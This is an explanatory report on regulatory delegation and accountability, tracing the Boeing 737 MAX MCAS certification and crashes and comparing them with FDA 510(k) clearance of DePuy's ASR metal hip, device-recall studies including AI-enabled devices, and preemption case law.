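Boeing could defend this design on paper because of the hazard rating it had given MCAS. Engineers rate each possible failure by how badly it would affect the flight, and the rating determines how rare the failure has to be. Boeing rated an unwanted activation of MCAS in normal flight as "major", meaning that it would add to the pilots' workload but they could cope. FAA guidance allows a major failure about once in 100,000 flight hours, but a catastrophic failure, one likely to destroy the aircraft, only about once in a billion hours, and only if no single fault can cause it.

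A fleet of 350 aircraft that each fly eight hours a day accumulates about a million flight hours a year. Ten of them could suffer a failure rated "major" every year and the fleet would still meet the standard for that rating. If pilots could not cope with the failure, the same rate would mean as many as ten crashes a year. A "catastrophic" rating would have ruled out relying on one sensor.

The lower rating depended on pilots reacting quickly, and FAA guidance assumed they would respond within four seconds. In a simulator in 2012, a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond to an unwanted MCAS activation and called the result "catastrophic". Boeing repeated this finding in at least six internal documents between 2015 and 2018, and at least four authorised representatives knew of it. The House committee found no evidence that anyone had told the FAA, though no rule required Boeing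 to do so. Boeing also did not redo its analysis of possible failures after strengthening MCAS in 2016.

The FAA knew that MCAS existed but lacked a clear account of how the system had changed. In 2013 Boeing employees worried in writing that if they emphasised MCAS as a new function, "there may be a greater certification and training impact". They decided to describe it to outsiders as an addition to Speed Trim, an older system that also adjusts the stabiliser, and an authorised representative agreed. Boeing later told the committee that it had repeatedly identified MCAS to regulators by name and called it new. The inspector general's timeline complicates both accounts. Courthouse News reported that FAA staff involved in flight testing learned of the changes to MCAS, but the engineers responsible for certifying the aircraft did not.

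Boeing had a strong financial reason to make the MAX seem familiar. It had promised Southwest Airlines a discount of at least $1 million per aircraft if the FAA required simulator training for pilots moving from the previous 737. Southwest had ordered 200 and could buy 191 more, so the promise could have cost Boeing nearly $400 million.

Hours after managers approved the stronger MCAS in March 2016, Boeing's chief technical pilot for the 737, Mark Forkner, asked the FAA to let the company remove MCAS from the pilots' operating manual. He told the agency that MCAS operated only far outside normal flight. The FAA officials who agreed did not know about the redesign, and the committee could not establish whether Boeing had coordinated the approval and the request. In January 2017 Forkner also asked the FAA to remove MCAS from the table of differences that determines what pilots need to learn.

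### The crashes

On 28 October 2018 a newly fitted sensor on a Lion Air MAX gave false readings, and MCAS pushed the nose down during a flight to Jakarta. A third pilot, who happened to be riding in the cockpit, told the crew to cut electrical power to the stabiliser, and they landed safely. The captain did not record this remedy in the maintenance log. The next morning a different crew took off in the same aircraft. MCAS activated more than 20 times before the aircraft crashed into the Java Sea, killing all 189 people on board.

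On 7 November, the FAA issued an emergency directive reminding pilots how to deal with unwanted stabiliser movement. Like Boeing's bulletin the day before, the directive did not mention MCAS. In an analysis that December, the FAA estimated that the MAX fleet could suffer about 15 fatal crashes over some 45 years of service without a software fix. The agency let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on the fix.

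On 10 March 2019, the left sensor on an Ethiopian Airlines MAX failed soon after take-off from Addis Ababa. MCAS activated four times in the six-minute flight, and all 157 people on board died. China, the European Union and Canada grounded the MAX before the FAA did on 13 March.

The decision to keep the MAX in service after the Lion Air crash is harder to defend than the original certificate. In 2017 the FAA's certification engineers did not know how MCAS worked, but by December 2018 the agency had a suspected cause for the crash and had itself forecast more deaths.

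### Too few staff, pressure and concealment

The inquiries found faults at the FAA and at Boeing that would need different remedies. One was that the FAA had too few staff. Its office overseeing Boeing had about 45 employees, including 24 engineers, only six of them senior. The office assigned two technical staff to each Boeing programme, and some of them were new to the work. The Joint Authorities Technical Review concluded that these shortages may have left too few specialists on the MAX. More engineers might have noticed that descriptions of MCAS in different documents did not match.

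The committee found that FAA managers had sided with Boeing against their own specialists over the MAX's rudder cables and the 787's lightning protection. More staff would not have helped in these cases. In an FAA survey, 56 per cent of respondents in the certification service said that outside pressure interfered with safety decisions. Only a quarter of staff in the wider safety organisation responded, and those with complaints may have been more likely to respond.

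Boeing's representatives were under pressure too. In a 2016 company survey, 39 per cent of respondents perceived undue pressure, and 29 per cent worried about the consequences of reporting it. That year one representative questioned whether pilots could handle repeated MCAS activations and false sensor readings. Boeing's test pilots discounted the concern, and it did not reach the FAA. The system failed even if nobody threatened him, because he raised the problem with his own employer, which decided that it broke no requirement.

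The evidence that Boeing concealed information is strongest for a cockpit alert that should have warned pilots when the two sensors disagreed. In 2017 Boeing discovered that the alert did not work on more than 80 per cent of MAX aircraft, including Lion Air's. It planned to fix the fault in 2020, and an authorised representative agreed. Boeing delivered about 200 aircraft before the first crash without telling airlines or the FAA about the fault. The evidence about MCAS is mixed, because Boeing disclosed parts of the system to different offices. The committee said it was difficult to know whether Boeing had removed MCAS from the manuals to deceive or through poor judgement.

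Airline Weekly's *737 MAX Accidents 'Horrific Culmination' of Boeing, FAA Missteps, House Says* reports that Republican members called the committee's report "partisan". In a statement published by AJOT, a transport trade journal, two of them stressed that the FAA had followed the certification process in force at the time. In its 2021 audit, the Department of Transportation OIG agreed, but it also found that the process had left the FAA with a significant misunderstanding of MCAS and that Boeing's ODA did not ensure that its representatives were independent enough. The FAA's compliance may clear individual officials of breaking rules, but it also makes the process look worse.

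### Could the FAA manage without delegation?

Supporters of delegation argue that a public agency could never employ enough specialists to check a modern airliner. The FAA has delegated certification work for more than 50 years, and most aviation authorities do the same. In 2018 four American manufacturers approved about 94 per cent of the certification work on their own aircraft. If the FAA took all this work back, it would have to hire thousands of engineers, many of them from the companies it regulates, or keep new aircraft waiting for years. The international reviewers did not think extensive delegation compromised safety, provided the agency stayed closely involved.

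US airlines also had a very good safety record before the crashes, with one passenger death between 2010 and 2018 while operating more than ten million flights a year. If the approval system had regularly let dangerous designs through, more passengers would very likely have died.

However, the American safety record is weaker evidence for the ODA than it seems. Good pilots, maintenance and air traffic control also kept passengers safe, and the FAA had approved many of the aircraft in service under the older system of individual designees. The ODA was not fully in place until 2009. The FAA grounded two Boeing models developed under it, the 787 in 2013 after battery fires and the MAX in 2019, though the committee did not blame the ODA for every problem with them. The American record also excludes the Lion Air and Ethiopian crashes because foreign airlines operated those flights, even though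 the FAA had certified the aircraft.

There are good reasons to delegate, but they do not justify how the FAA delegated at Boeing. The agency could have let Boeing's engineers check familiar parts and reviewed MCAS, the new flight-control software, itself. It could also have appointed and supervised the representatives individually, as it once had. The FAA had intended the ODA to free its own staff for new and critical features, but it failed to recognise that MCAS was new or critical.

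### Who answered for the crashes

In January 2021 federal prosecutors charged Boeing with conspiring to defraud the United States, alleging that two of its technical pilots had deceived the FAA group that sets pilot training about how MCAS worked. The prosecutors treated the FAA as a victim of Boeing, not as a participant in a bad approval. Boeing avoided trial through a deferred prosecution agreement, under which prosecutors would drop the charge after three years if the company met its terms. Boeing agreed to pay about $2.5 billion, of which $1.77 billion went to airlines, $500 million to the victims' families, and $243.6 million to the government as a penalty.

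Forkner was the only person prosecutors brought to trial. His lawyers argued that Boeing's engineers had not told him about the changes to MCAS and that he was a scapegoat. A Texas jury acquitted him of fraud in March 2022 after deliberating for less than two hours. The verdict shows how hard it is to convict one person when information about a design is scattered among many, but it does not prove that Boeing was honest with the FAA.

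The case against Boeing lasted much longer. In 2023 Judge Reed O'Connor wrote that the company's offence might be "the deadliest corporate crime in our nation's history". In May 2024 prosecutors said that Boeing had broken the agreement by failing to set up an adequate compliance programme, and that July it agreed to plead guilty. O'Connor rejected the plea deal in December, partly because of how an independent monitor would be chosen. In 2025 prosecutors agreed to drop the case if Boeing paid or invested about $1.1 billion, including $444.5 million more for the families. O'Connor dismissed the charge that November, writing that he did not think this served the public interest but that he had no power to refuse. Families then asked a federal appeals court to revive the prosecution.

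Boeing's board dismissed its chief executive, Dennis Muilenburg, in December 2019. He left with benefits worth about $62 million and later paid $1 million to settle claims by the securities regulator that he had misled investors after the crashes.

The FAA's leaders suffered much less. Michael Huerta, who ran the agency when it certified the MAX, had finished his term before either crash. Ali Bahrami, its head of aviation safety from 2017, faced congressional questioning and retired in 2021. Steve Dickson became administrator after the grounding. He resigned in February 2022, according to a timeline by Union College, but cited family reasons. Prosecutors charged no FAA official. Staff of the Senate Commerce Committee concluded that senior FAA leaders may have obstructed the inspector general's review of the crashes.

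### The families' claims against the FAA

Most families sued Boeing, which in 2021 accepted liability for the Ethiopian crash. It settled most of these cases, and in November 2025 a Chicago jury awarded more than $28 million to the family of one passenger. Some families also wanted to hold the FAA accountable. In July 2019 relatives of an Ethiopian passenger gave notice that they would seek $800 million from the agency. According to KUOW's *Boeing crash family serves notice it will sue FAA* (2019), they planned to argue that the FAA had failed to enforce its own regulations when it let Boeing publish a manual that omitted MCAS.

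A claim of this kind must overcome the discretionary function exception, which protects official choices that are open to policy analysis. The statute permits the FAA to delegate but does not require it, so delegation was a choice. The Supreme Court's decision in *Varig* had already protected the FAA's choices about how closely to check manufacturers. Mark Dombroff, who had defended the agency in that case, told The Points Guy, a travel website, that the same reasoning covered the MAX.

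The complaint about the manual is more promising because it might rest on a binding rule. The Joint Authorities Technical Review found that the FAA-approved flight manual lacked some operating procedures that the regulations required. FAA guidance had allowed Boeing to put them in a separate manual, which Boeing could change without the agency's approval. But the government could reply that the rule bound Boeing rather than the FAA and covered procedures for pilots, not descriptions of software.

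In *Grounded*, a law journal comment, Nunn (2020) suggested another way round the exception. Congress allows delegation only to qualified people. If the FAA knew that commercial pressure was guiding Boeing's representatives, they might not have been qualified, however good their engineering, and the agency would have had no discretion to use them. But someone at the FAA has to judge who is qualified, and a court could easily regard that judgement as policy. Mike Danko, a lawyer who represents crash victims, pointed instead to a 2005 appeals court ruling that an agency cannot "abdicate its responsibility". That argument would have been stronger if the FAA had let Boeing issue the type certificate, but the agency kept some of the work and signed the certificate itself.

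Even a family that won all these arguments would have faced the Federal Tort Claims Act's exclusion of "any claim arising in a foreign country". The Supreme Court interpreted these words in *Sosa v. Alvarez-Machain* (2004). US drug agents had arranged for Mexicans to abduct a doctor in Mexico and bring him to the United States for trial. He was never convicted, and he sued the government. The appeals court let his claim proceed because officials had planned the abduction in California. The Supreme Court reversed, holding that the exception covers every injury suffered abroad, wherever the careless or wrongful act took place. Courts in the 1940s usually applied the law of the place of injury, and Congress had not wanted foreign law to determine what the United States owed.

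FAA officials worked on the MAX in the United States, but the passengers on the Ethiopian Airlines flight died in Ethiopia, so *Sosa* bars their families' claims whatever mistakes those officials made. This includes claims for the eight Americans on board, because the exception depends on where the injury occurred, not on the victim's nationality. The US government could make much the same argument about the Lion Air crash in the sea off Indonesia, although maritime law complicates that argument. No family is known to have recovered damages from the FAA.

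Under *Sosa*, the FAA's exposure to lawsuits depends on where an aircraft crashes. If the same faulty sensor had brought down a MAX in Ohio, the families could at least have asked a court to examine how the FAA delegated certification. An FAA certificate influences other countries' approvals, and Boeing sells aircraft worldwide, so people abroad rely on the agency's work but have almost no prospect of suing it.

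### Stricter after the crashes, then looser

The FAA grounded the MAX for 20 months. Before lifting the order in November 2020, it required changes to MCAS so that it compared both sensors, acted only once for each high reading, and left pilots enough control to overcome it. The agency also required simulator training, and FAA Administrator Steve Dickson flew the aircraft himself. The FAA (2021) explained that its own staff would inspect each new MAX and issue the airworthiness certificate, a task it had previously left largely to Boeing. However, Senate Commerce Committee staff reported that Boeing had improperly influenced simulator tests of how quickly pilots reacted to an MCAS failure.

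The long grounding cost Boeing and its customers many billions of dollars, but it probably caused few deaths, because airlines could fly other aircraft. Patients who wait for a new drug may have no alternative. The FAA therefore had more room for caution than a drug regulator would have in the same position.

In December 2020 Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act, which addressed several of the failures. Manufacturers must now tell the FAA about systems that can act on the flight controls without a pilot's command. The FAA must approve the individuals whom companies such as Boeing appoint to act on the agency's behalf, and it can fine a company that interferes with their work. It must also examine the safety assumptions behind critical features before delegating decisions about them. These rules restored some of the direct supervision that the ODA had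 removed, but Boeing still pays the representatives. In February 2024 an expert panel ordered by Congress reported that Boeing had reduced, but not eliminated, the opportunities for retaliation against them.

A month earlier, an error in building one aircraft had shown that the FAA was still missing problems at Boeing. On 5 January 2024 a panel filling an unused doorway blew out of an Alaska Airlines MAX 9 soon after it left Portland, Oregon, but nobody died. Boeing workers had removed the panel, called a door plug, during a factory repair and had not replaced the four bolts that held it. Even a perfect review of the MAX's design would not have prevented this. The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates accidents, chiefly blamed Boeing's training and supervision of its workers, but also found the FAA's inspections ineffective. The FAA's new administrator, Mike Whitaker, told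 Congress that the agency's approach had been "too hands-off".

The FAA responded more severely than it had after the Lion Air crash. It grounded 171 MAX 9s the next day, sent more inspectors into the factories, and soon capped MAX production at 38 aircraft a month. The cap put pressure on Boeing that a fine could not. In 2015, when Boeing was earning billions of dollars a year, the agency had settled a series of safety cases for $12 million.

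Certification of later versions also slowed. Boeing had expected to deliver the smaller MAX 7 in 2019 and the larger MAX 10 in 2020, but neither had been certified by the start of 2026. FAA caution was one reason, but Boeing also had to redesign an engine anti-ice system that could overheat, after it withdrew its request for a temporary exemption in January 2024. The 2020 act would have required modern crew alerts on any aircraft certified after December 2022, but when Boeing missed the deadline, Congress exempted both versions in return for other safety improvements.

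In 2025 the FAA began to return powers to Boeing. It renewed the company's ODA for three years in the spring. From late September it let Boeing issue airworthiness certificates for some MAX and 787 aircraft, with the company and the agency taking alternate weeks. In October it raised the limit on MAX production to 42 a month. The FAA said that sharing the certificates would let its inspectors spend more time watching Boeing build the aircraft, which is the reason it has long given for delegating. That reason may be better this time, since the missing bolts were a production fault that inspectors on the factory floor might have caught. But the inspector general's recommendation to update the Changed Product Rule, under which Boeing had added MCAS to a design from 1967, remained open.

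## Metal hip implants and FDA clearance by comparison

American medical device makers can rely on older products even more heavily than Boeing did with the 737. Most new devices that need FDA review reach the market because the agency agrees they are substantially equivalent to something already on sale, usually without a clinical trial. In 2010, Johnson & Johnson's subsidiary DePuy Orthopaedics recalled a metal hip that had reached American patients this way. Surgeons had implanted about 93,000 of its ASR hips worldwide, and in British data about one patient in eight needed another operation within five years. Johnson & Johnson agreed to pay billions of dollars to injured patients. They could sue partly because the FDA had examined the hip so lightly.

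### Premarket approval and 510(k) clearance

The Medical Device Amendments of 1976 divided devices into three classes by risk. Class I includes toothbrushes and tongue depressors, class II includes infusion pumps and powered wheelchairs, and class III includes pacemakers and other devices that can do serious harm if they fail. Congress intended class III devices to go through premarket approval (PMA), which requires the manufacturer to provide reasonable assurance that the device is safe and effective.

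1. The manufacturer tests the device in the laboratory and gets the FDA's permission to try it in patients.
2. It runs a clinical study and submits the results, along with details of the design, the manufacturing process and the label.
3. FDA staff review the application and often consult a panel of outside experts. The agency's rules allow 180 days, but *Recall Rates of Total Knee Arthroplasty Devices* notes that reviews generally take longer.
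4. If the FDA approves the device, the manufacturer has to make it as approved and apply again, usually for a "supplement", before making changes that affect safety.

510(k) clearance is named after a section of the Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act. The clearance requires a comparison instead of direct proof of safety.

1. The manufacturer picks a predicate, a device already legally on the market.
2. It shows that the new device has the same intended use.
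3. It shows that the technology is also the same, or that any differences raise no new kinds of safety question and leave the device at least as safe and effective. Laboratory tests are often enough.
4. If the FDA agrees, it clears the device, which can then serve as a predicate for the next one.

Congress allowed clearance by comparison because thousands of devices were already on sale in 1976, and requiring clinical trials only for new devices would have left the market to the makers of the old ones. The concession later became the normal route to market. From 2008 to 2017, the FDA cleared about 2,825 devices a year and gave original premarket approval to about 31, according to *Risk of Recall Among Medical Devices* (Dubin, Simon and colleagues, 2021). The Supreme Court noted in 1996 that the agency spent an average of 1,200 hours on a premarket approval and 20 on a clearance.

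Premarket approval has weaknesses too. Dubin and colleagues cite earlier research that found only 27 per cent of the studies supporting approved heart devices were randomised. Manufacturers can also change an approved device through a long series of supplements, some with little or no clinical evidence, until it differs greatly from the version tested in patients.

The law also let some class III devices use the 510(k) route until the FDA moved them to a lower class or required premarket approval. In 1990 Congress told the agency to set a schedule for finishing this work. At the end of 2012 the FDA was still clearing 19 types of class III device by comparison, including metal-on-metal hips.

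### How one hip took both routes

An ordinary artificial hip has a metal ball and a plastic cup, and the plastic gradually wears away. Engineers hoped that a very smooth metal ball in a metal cup would last longer because a film of fluid would keep the surfaces apart. DePuy developed the ASR to compete with a popular British metal hip, the Birmingham Hip Resurfacing. DePuy sold the ASR in two versions. The ASR resurfacing capped the top of the thigh bone with metal, while the ASR XL, a total hip replacement, replaced the top of the bone with a metal ball on a stem.

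Both versions went on sale in Europe in 2003. *Out of joint* (Cohen, 2011), a BMJ investigation, reported that European rules did not require DePuy to test them in patients first. The company tested them on machines that simulate wear, and BSI, a private British notified body, assessed them. Australia's regulator then admitted the hips in 2004 and 2005 after an evaluation by BSI, according to *High revision rates*, part of a Senate committee's report published by the Parliament of Australia. The hips therefore entered both markets on the judgement of the same private body.

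The FDA required premarket approval and a clinical study only for the resurfacing version, because resurfacing was a new technique. A French agency's summary of the study, which Cohen cites, put the fracture rate at 4.9 per cent over two years, whereas experienced surgeons should expect no more than 1 per cent a year. FDA reviewers asked why one experienced surgeon had so many fractures. DePuy gave the questions to a marketing representative, who was to draft answers for the surgeon to sign. The company withdrew its application in 2009, and the FDA never approved the resurfacing version.

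The FDA cleared the ASR XL through the 510(k) route without a clinical study. *The 510(k) Ancestry of a Metal-on-Metal Hip Implant* (Ardaugh, Graves and Redberg, New England Journal of Medicine, 2013) dates the clearance it examines to July 2008, though American surgeons had been using the ASR XL since 2005, presumably under an earlier clearance. The paper traces the device's predicates, and their predicates in turn, back more than five decades through 95 devices.

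The chain ended with three metal hips from before 1976: the McKee-Farrar, the Ring and the Sivash. Surgeons had stopped using them long before the ASR XL because these hips needed replacing much more often than others. RAPS's *Regulatory 'Loophole' Allowing Unsafe Devices to be Marketed, Say Researchers* (2013) explains that the surface, metal-on-metal joint and large ball of DePuy's ASR XL each resembled something in an earlier device, but no earlier device had all three. The combination mattered because the size of the ball affects how the metal surfaces wear.

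Long chains of comparisons can also hide a gradual decline. Suppose each new hip fails 10 per cent more often than the one before, a difference too small for laboratory tests to detect. After ten generations the failure rate will be about 2.6 times the original, even though each comparison with the previous hip looked fair.

A device could still serve as a predicate after its maker had voluntarily recalled it, unless the FDA had formally removed it from the market or a court had ruled against it. According to RAPS, Jeffrey Shuren, then head of the FDA's device centre, said in 2012 that the law obliged his staff to accept comparisons with recalled devices, and he wanted Congress to close the loophole.

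### Registries, the recall and the settlements

The first strong statistical evidence against the ASR came from joint registries, which record every hip operation in a country and count how many patients need a second operation, called a revision. About 1 per cent of hips normally need revision each year. In 2007 the Australian registry reported a revision rate of 5.16 per cent for the ASR after two years. Cohen reports that the registry warned DePuy and the Australian regulators 17 times between 2007 and 2009.

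DePuy blamed surgeons for positioning the implants badly. The registry's data contradicted this, because surgeons who did many of these operations had the same failure rate as those who did few. Tony Nargol, an English surgeon who had switched from the Birmingham hip to the ASR, found destroyed muscle and soft tissue around some of his patients' implants. DePuy managers wrote in internal emails that they hoped to present his cases as the result of poor technique. One of the company's own engineers reported in 2007 that 30 per cent of women in a two-year study had markedly raised levels of metal in their blood.

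DePuy withdrew the ASR from Australia in December 2009, citing declining demand, and from the rest of the world in August 2010. By then the registry for England and Wales showed that about 12 per cent of patients with the resurfacing version and 13 per cent with the ASR XL had needed a revision within five years. The Australian figures were lower, at 10.9 and 7.8 per cent. The Birmingham hip, another metal-on-metal joint, had a British five-year revision rate of 4.3 per cent, according to slides from Newcastle University.

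A trial before approval could probably have caught the problem, because the failure was common. Suppose 2 per cent of ordinary hips and 5 per cent of a new design need revision within two years. If 500 patients receive each, doctors will see about 10 revisions in one group and 25 in the other, a difference unlikely to be due to chance. The British regulator argued that studies before approval may be too small and short to reveal such failures, but that is certain only for rare ones. The FDA's experience with the resurfacing version also counts against the regulator's argument, because a study did expose trouble there.

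In November 2013 DePuy agreed to compensate Americans who had already had their ASR hips replaced. Johnson & Johnson's *DePuy Announces U.S. Settlement Agreement to Compensate ASR™ Hip System Patients* (2013) valued the deal at about $2.5 billion for an estimated 8,000 patients. Seewer and Perrone's *J&J to pay $2.5B to settle hip replacement lawsuits* (2013) put the payment at roughly $250,000 each. DePuy extended the programme twice for patients with later revisions. It had resolved more than 10,000 claims by 2019, when about 1,700 American plaintiffs were still suing, according to Johnson & Johnson's *Legal Proceedings* (2019). The company also settled class actions in Australia and Canada. It has maintained that it acted responsibly.

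The certifiers faced few consequences. No FDA official is known to have lost a job over the ASR, and the discretionary function exception would probably have protected the agency from a claim that it had judged the comparison badly. In Australia, the regulator had to explain its actions to the Senate inquiry, whose members saw merit in requiring at least two years of clinical evidence before approval.

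### What recalls reveal about the 510(k) route

Critics of the 510(k) route needed evidence about devices other than the ASR. Zuckerman and colleagues (2011), in *Medical device recalls and the FDA approval process*, examined 113 recalls between 2005 and 2009 of devices that the FDA thought could cause serious harm or death. The agency had cleared 80 of these devices (71 per cent) through 510(k) and approved 21 (19 per cent) through the stricter PMA route, while eight had been exempt from review. Thirteen of the 80 cleared devices belonged to class III, for which Congress had intended PMA.

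In the same year, a committee of the Institute of Medicine, which advises the US government on health, called for the FDA to replace the 510(k) process. The FDA had commissioned the committee's study. The committee concluded that the process could not become a proper test of safety and effectiveness, because the statute required only a comparison with older devices that nobody had systematically assessed. It also complained that the FDA collected too little information after sale for anyone to know whether cleared devices were generally dangerous, and it did not claim that they were.

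The main statistical reply is that cleared devices should make up most of any list of recalls, because about 99 per cent of devices using either route come through 510(k). Dubin and colleagues counted all devices that entered the market by each route from 2008 to 2017 and followed them until the end of 2019.

| | 510(k) clearance | Premarket approval |
|---|---|---|
| Devices | 28,246 | 310 |
| Recalled at least once | 3,012 (10.7%) | 84 (27.1%) |
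| Recalled for the most serious hazards | 216 (0.8%) | 16 (5.2%) |

Nearly nine in ten cleared devices had no recall. After allowing for time on the market, devices with premarket approval had 2.7 times the recall rate of cleared devices and 7.3 times the rate of the most serious recalls. A later count, *Risk of Recall Among Plastic Surgery Devices* (2026), points to a similar overall risk. Among devices the FDA cleared between 2008 and 2023, manufacturers had recalled 11.4 per cent of those used outside plastic surgery and 6.2 per cent of plastic surgery devices.

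These figures do not show that clinical trials make devices more dangerous, because premarket approval covers the riskiest products, which the FDA and their makers watch more closely afterwards. A faulty pacemaker is far more likely to prompt a serious recall than a faulty wheelchair, whichever route it took. Neither set of totals shows whether a particular risky device would have done less harm if the FDA had demanded a trial, which is the relevant question for policy. Joint replacements are a better place to look for harm than devices in general. The American Academy of Orthopaedic Surgeons puts the ten-year recall risk of hip and knee implants at 25 per cent, more than double the figure for orthopaedic devices overall.

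Two studies in 2023 tested the clearance system's reliance on predicates, which the ASR had made notorious. Kadakia and colleagues (2023), in *Use of Recalled Devices in New Device Authorizations*, started with 156 cleared devices whose makers had issued the most serious kind of recall between 2017 and 2021. They could identify predicates for 127 of the devices, and 56 of those 127 had relied on a predicate that had also had such a recall. Devices that relied on predicates with such recalls were 6.4 times as likely to have one themselves as devices that relied on matched predicates.

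Everhart and colleagues (2023), in *Association Between Regulatory Submission Characteristics and Recalls of Medical Devices*, used software to extract predicates from the public files of 35,176 devices. The average chance of recall was 11.4 per cent. Citing predicates with three or more ongoing recalls was associated with an increase of about 9 percentage points, though fewer than one device in a hundred cited such predicates. Part of the link in both studies may come from the type of product, since a new ventilator shares its predecessor's hazards even if its maker has corrected the old fault. Still, a recalled predicate is easy for a reviewer to spot and a sensible reason to ask for more evidence.

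### Recalls of AI-enabled devices

Software worsens a long-standing problem with clearance by comparison. Two programs may both look for strokes on brain scans, but one can misread scans that the other reads correctly, because their developers trained them on different images. The FDA cleared nearly all AI-enabled devices on the American market through 510(k), which does not require developers to test them on new patients.

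*Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Lee, Kramer and colleagues, 2025) matched 950 AI-enabled devices to the FDA's recall records. Manufacturers had recalled 60 of them (6.3 per cent), some many times, for a total of 182 recalls. Wrong diagnoses or measurements accounted for 109 of the recalls. About 43 per cent of recalls came within a year of clearance, roughly twice the proportion for all cleared devices. Devices with no reported clinical validation had 2.8 times the odds of recall, after adjustment for company type, medical specialty and period of clearance.

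*Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Ren, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) found a similar pattern among 903 devices, 43 of which were recalled. Recall rates were 2.6 per cent for devices with a clinical performance study and 7.8 per cent for those without. Much of this gap may have other causes. For example, devices that combined software with hardware had far more recalls than software alone. In a model that adjusted for such differences, the one-year recall risk of a typical device was 3.7 per cent with a study and 4.9 per cent without, and both estimates were highly uncertain.

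The two samples overlap heavily, so the second study does not independently confirm the first. Together they support asking for clinical evidence, but they do not show how many recalls it would prevent. Lee and colleagues suggest, as a compromise, that the FDA grant clearances that expire unless the manufacturer supplies confirming data. That would let patients use a promising device early without letting its maker put off providing evidence indefinitely.

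### How approval can block a lawsuit

An injured patient's right to sue depends heavily on which route the device took to market. The 1976 law has a preemption clause that bars states from setting safety requirements for devices if those requirements are "different from, or in addition to" federal ones. Manufacturers argued that the clause covers damages as well as state regulations, because a company that a jury orders to pay for an unsafe design must change the design or keep paying, much as if the state had banned it.

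In *Medtronic v. Lohr* (1996), the Supreme Court refused to apply this argument to a device cleared through 510(k). Lora Lohr had needed emergency surgery after her pacemaker failed, and she blamed a wire that the FDA had cleared by comparison. All nine justices agreed that she could claim the design was defective, because the agency had decided only that the wire was equivalent to an older one and had not required Medtronic to use any particular design. The Court also ruled, five to four, that she could challenge how the company had made the pacemaker and what warnings it had given.

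The Supreme Court reached the opposite result for a device with premarket approval in *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008). A balloon catheter burst in Charles Riegel's coronary artery during a 1996 operation. His doctor had used it in a heavily calcified artery, against the label's advice, and inflated it beyond its rated pressure. Riegel and his wife alleged that the catheter's design, manufacture and label were faulty. The Court ruled eight to one for Medtronic, because the FDA had reviewed the safety of this particular catheter and Medtronic could not change the approved design without permission. Justice Antonin Scalia argued that the agency weighs the lives a device saves against the deaths it causes, while a jury sees only the injured patient.

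Patients can still sue over a device with premarket approval if the manufacturer broke a federal requirement and state law imposes a matching duty. Suppose the FDA approves a catheter with walls half a millimetre thick, and the factory makes some thinner. A patient hurt by one of the thinner catheters can sue, but a patient hurt by one with the approved thickness cannot sue on the ground that half a millimetre was too thin.

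In *Buckman v. Plaintiffs' Legal Committee* (2001), patients with screws in their spines claimed that the manufacturer had obtained FDA clearance by lying. The FDA had twice refused to clear the screws for spinal use. The manufacturer and its consultant, Buckman, then applied for and received clearance to use them in the long bones of the arms and legs, and surgeons put them in spines. The Supreme Court unanimously rejected the claim that Buckman had deceived the agency. The justices held that punishing such fraud was the FDA's job and that the threat of lawsuits would lead applicants to overload reviewers with unnecessary documents.

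| Patient's complaint | Device cleared through 510(k) | Device with premarket approval |
|---|---|---|
| The design was unsafe | Can usually sue the manufacturer | Blocked if the manufacturer kept to the approved design |
| The factory departed from federal requirements | Can usually sue | Can sue if state law imposes a matching duty |
| The manufacturer deceived the FDA | Blocked if the claim rests on the deception alone | Blocked if the claim rests on the deception alone |
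| The FDA judged the device badly | Government usually immune | Government usually immune |

### When nobody has to pay

Premarket approval, the most demanding American route, can leave an injured patient with no one to sue for a dangerous design. The FDA's approval shields the manufacturer, and the FDA is immune because approving the device took judgement. Patients with DePuy's ASR XL hip were better placed to sue because 510(k) clearance gave the company no such protection. If the FDA had granted the same hip premarket approval, many of their claims would probably have failed.

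Patients with the Birmingham hip, which had premarket approval, did run into this obstacle. In 2018 a federal judge in Maryland dismissed some of their claims against its manufacturer, Smith & Nephew, but let others proceed, including a complaint that the company had failed to report problems to the FDA. The manufacturer's protection may also extend to a design never tested in patients. Medtronic's Sprint Fidelis, a defibrillator wire that tended to fracture, had reached the market as a supplement to an older approval. A federal appeals court rejected the patients' consolidated claims in 2010, but Medtronic nevertheless agreed to pay $268 million to settle lawsuits over the wire.

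Scalia's argument deserves weight, because if juries could punish every approved design that hurt someone, companies might drop devices that save many more people than they injure. But when the FDA approves a device, it knows only the trial results and what the manufacturer has disclosed, and a fault may emerge years later. Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg, the lone dissenter in *Riegel*, doubted that Congress had meant to take away patients' right to compensation when it passed a law to protect them. Congress set up a fund for the injured when it limited lawsuits over childhood vaccines, but it created nothing similar for devices. Members of Congress introduced bills to reverse *Riegel* in 2008 and 2009, but none passed.

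This does not make the 510(k) route better for patients overall. A clinical trial of the ASR XL might well have kept it off the American market, as happened with the resurfacing version, and patients would rather have a working hip than $250,000 for a failed one. Premarket approval prevents some injuries but leaves people who are still injured with fewer remedies. Congress could keep that protection and make up for the lost remedies by funding a compensation scheme, perhaps with a small charge on each approved device.

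### 510(k) reform since the recall

The FDA became stricter about metal hips. In May 2011 it ordered their manufacturers to study patients who already had them (Pew Charitable Trusts, *Delays and Difficulties in Assessing Metal-on-Metal Hip Implants*, 2012). In 2016 it required premarket approval for metal-on-metal total hip replacements, 26 years after Congress told it to plan the transition. No manufacturer has since received that approval. Other kinds of hip implant are still sold, so patients have probably lost little.

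The agency changed the wider 510(k) system much less. It rejected the Institute of Medicine's advice to replace the process. In 2018 its leaders proposed steering manufacturers away from predicates more than ten years old, but Everhart and colleagues later found that devices were slightly less likely to be recalled when their newest predicate was older. A long record of safe use may be a better sign of safety than a modern design. The FDA also created an optional version of 510(k) that lets manufacturers of some familiar devices show that their products meet set performance standards, according to Citeline's *Standards, Not Predicates Emphasized In Finalized Alternative 510(k) Pathway*.

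In September 2023 the FDA published three draft guidance documents on predicates, clinical data and implants, as Medtech Insight's *FDA Issues Three Draft Guidance Documents* reported. The draft on predicates advised manufacturers to avoid devices with unresolved safety problems or design-related recalls. This addressed the main criticism of the ASR's clearance, but guidance does not bind manufacturers, and only Congress can make a recalled predicate ineligible in every case. In early 2026 the FDA still had the document on an "Under Construction" list.

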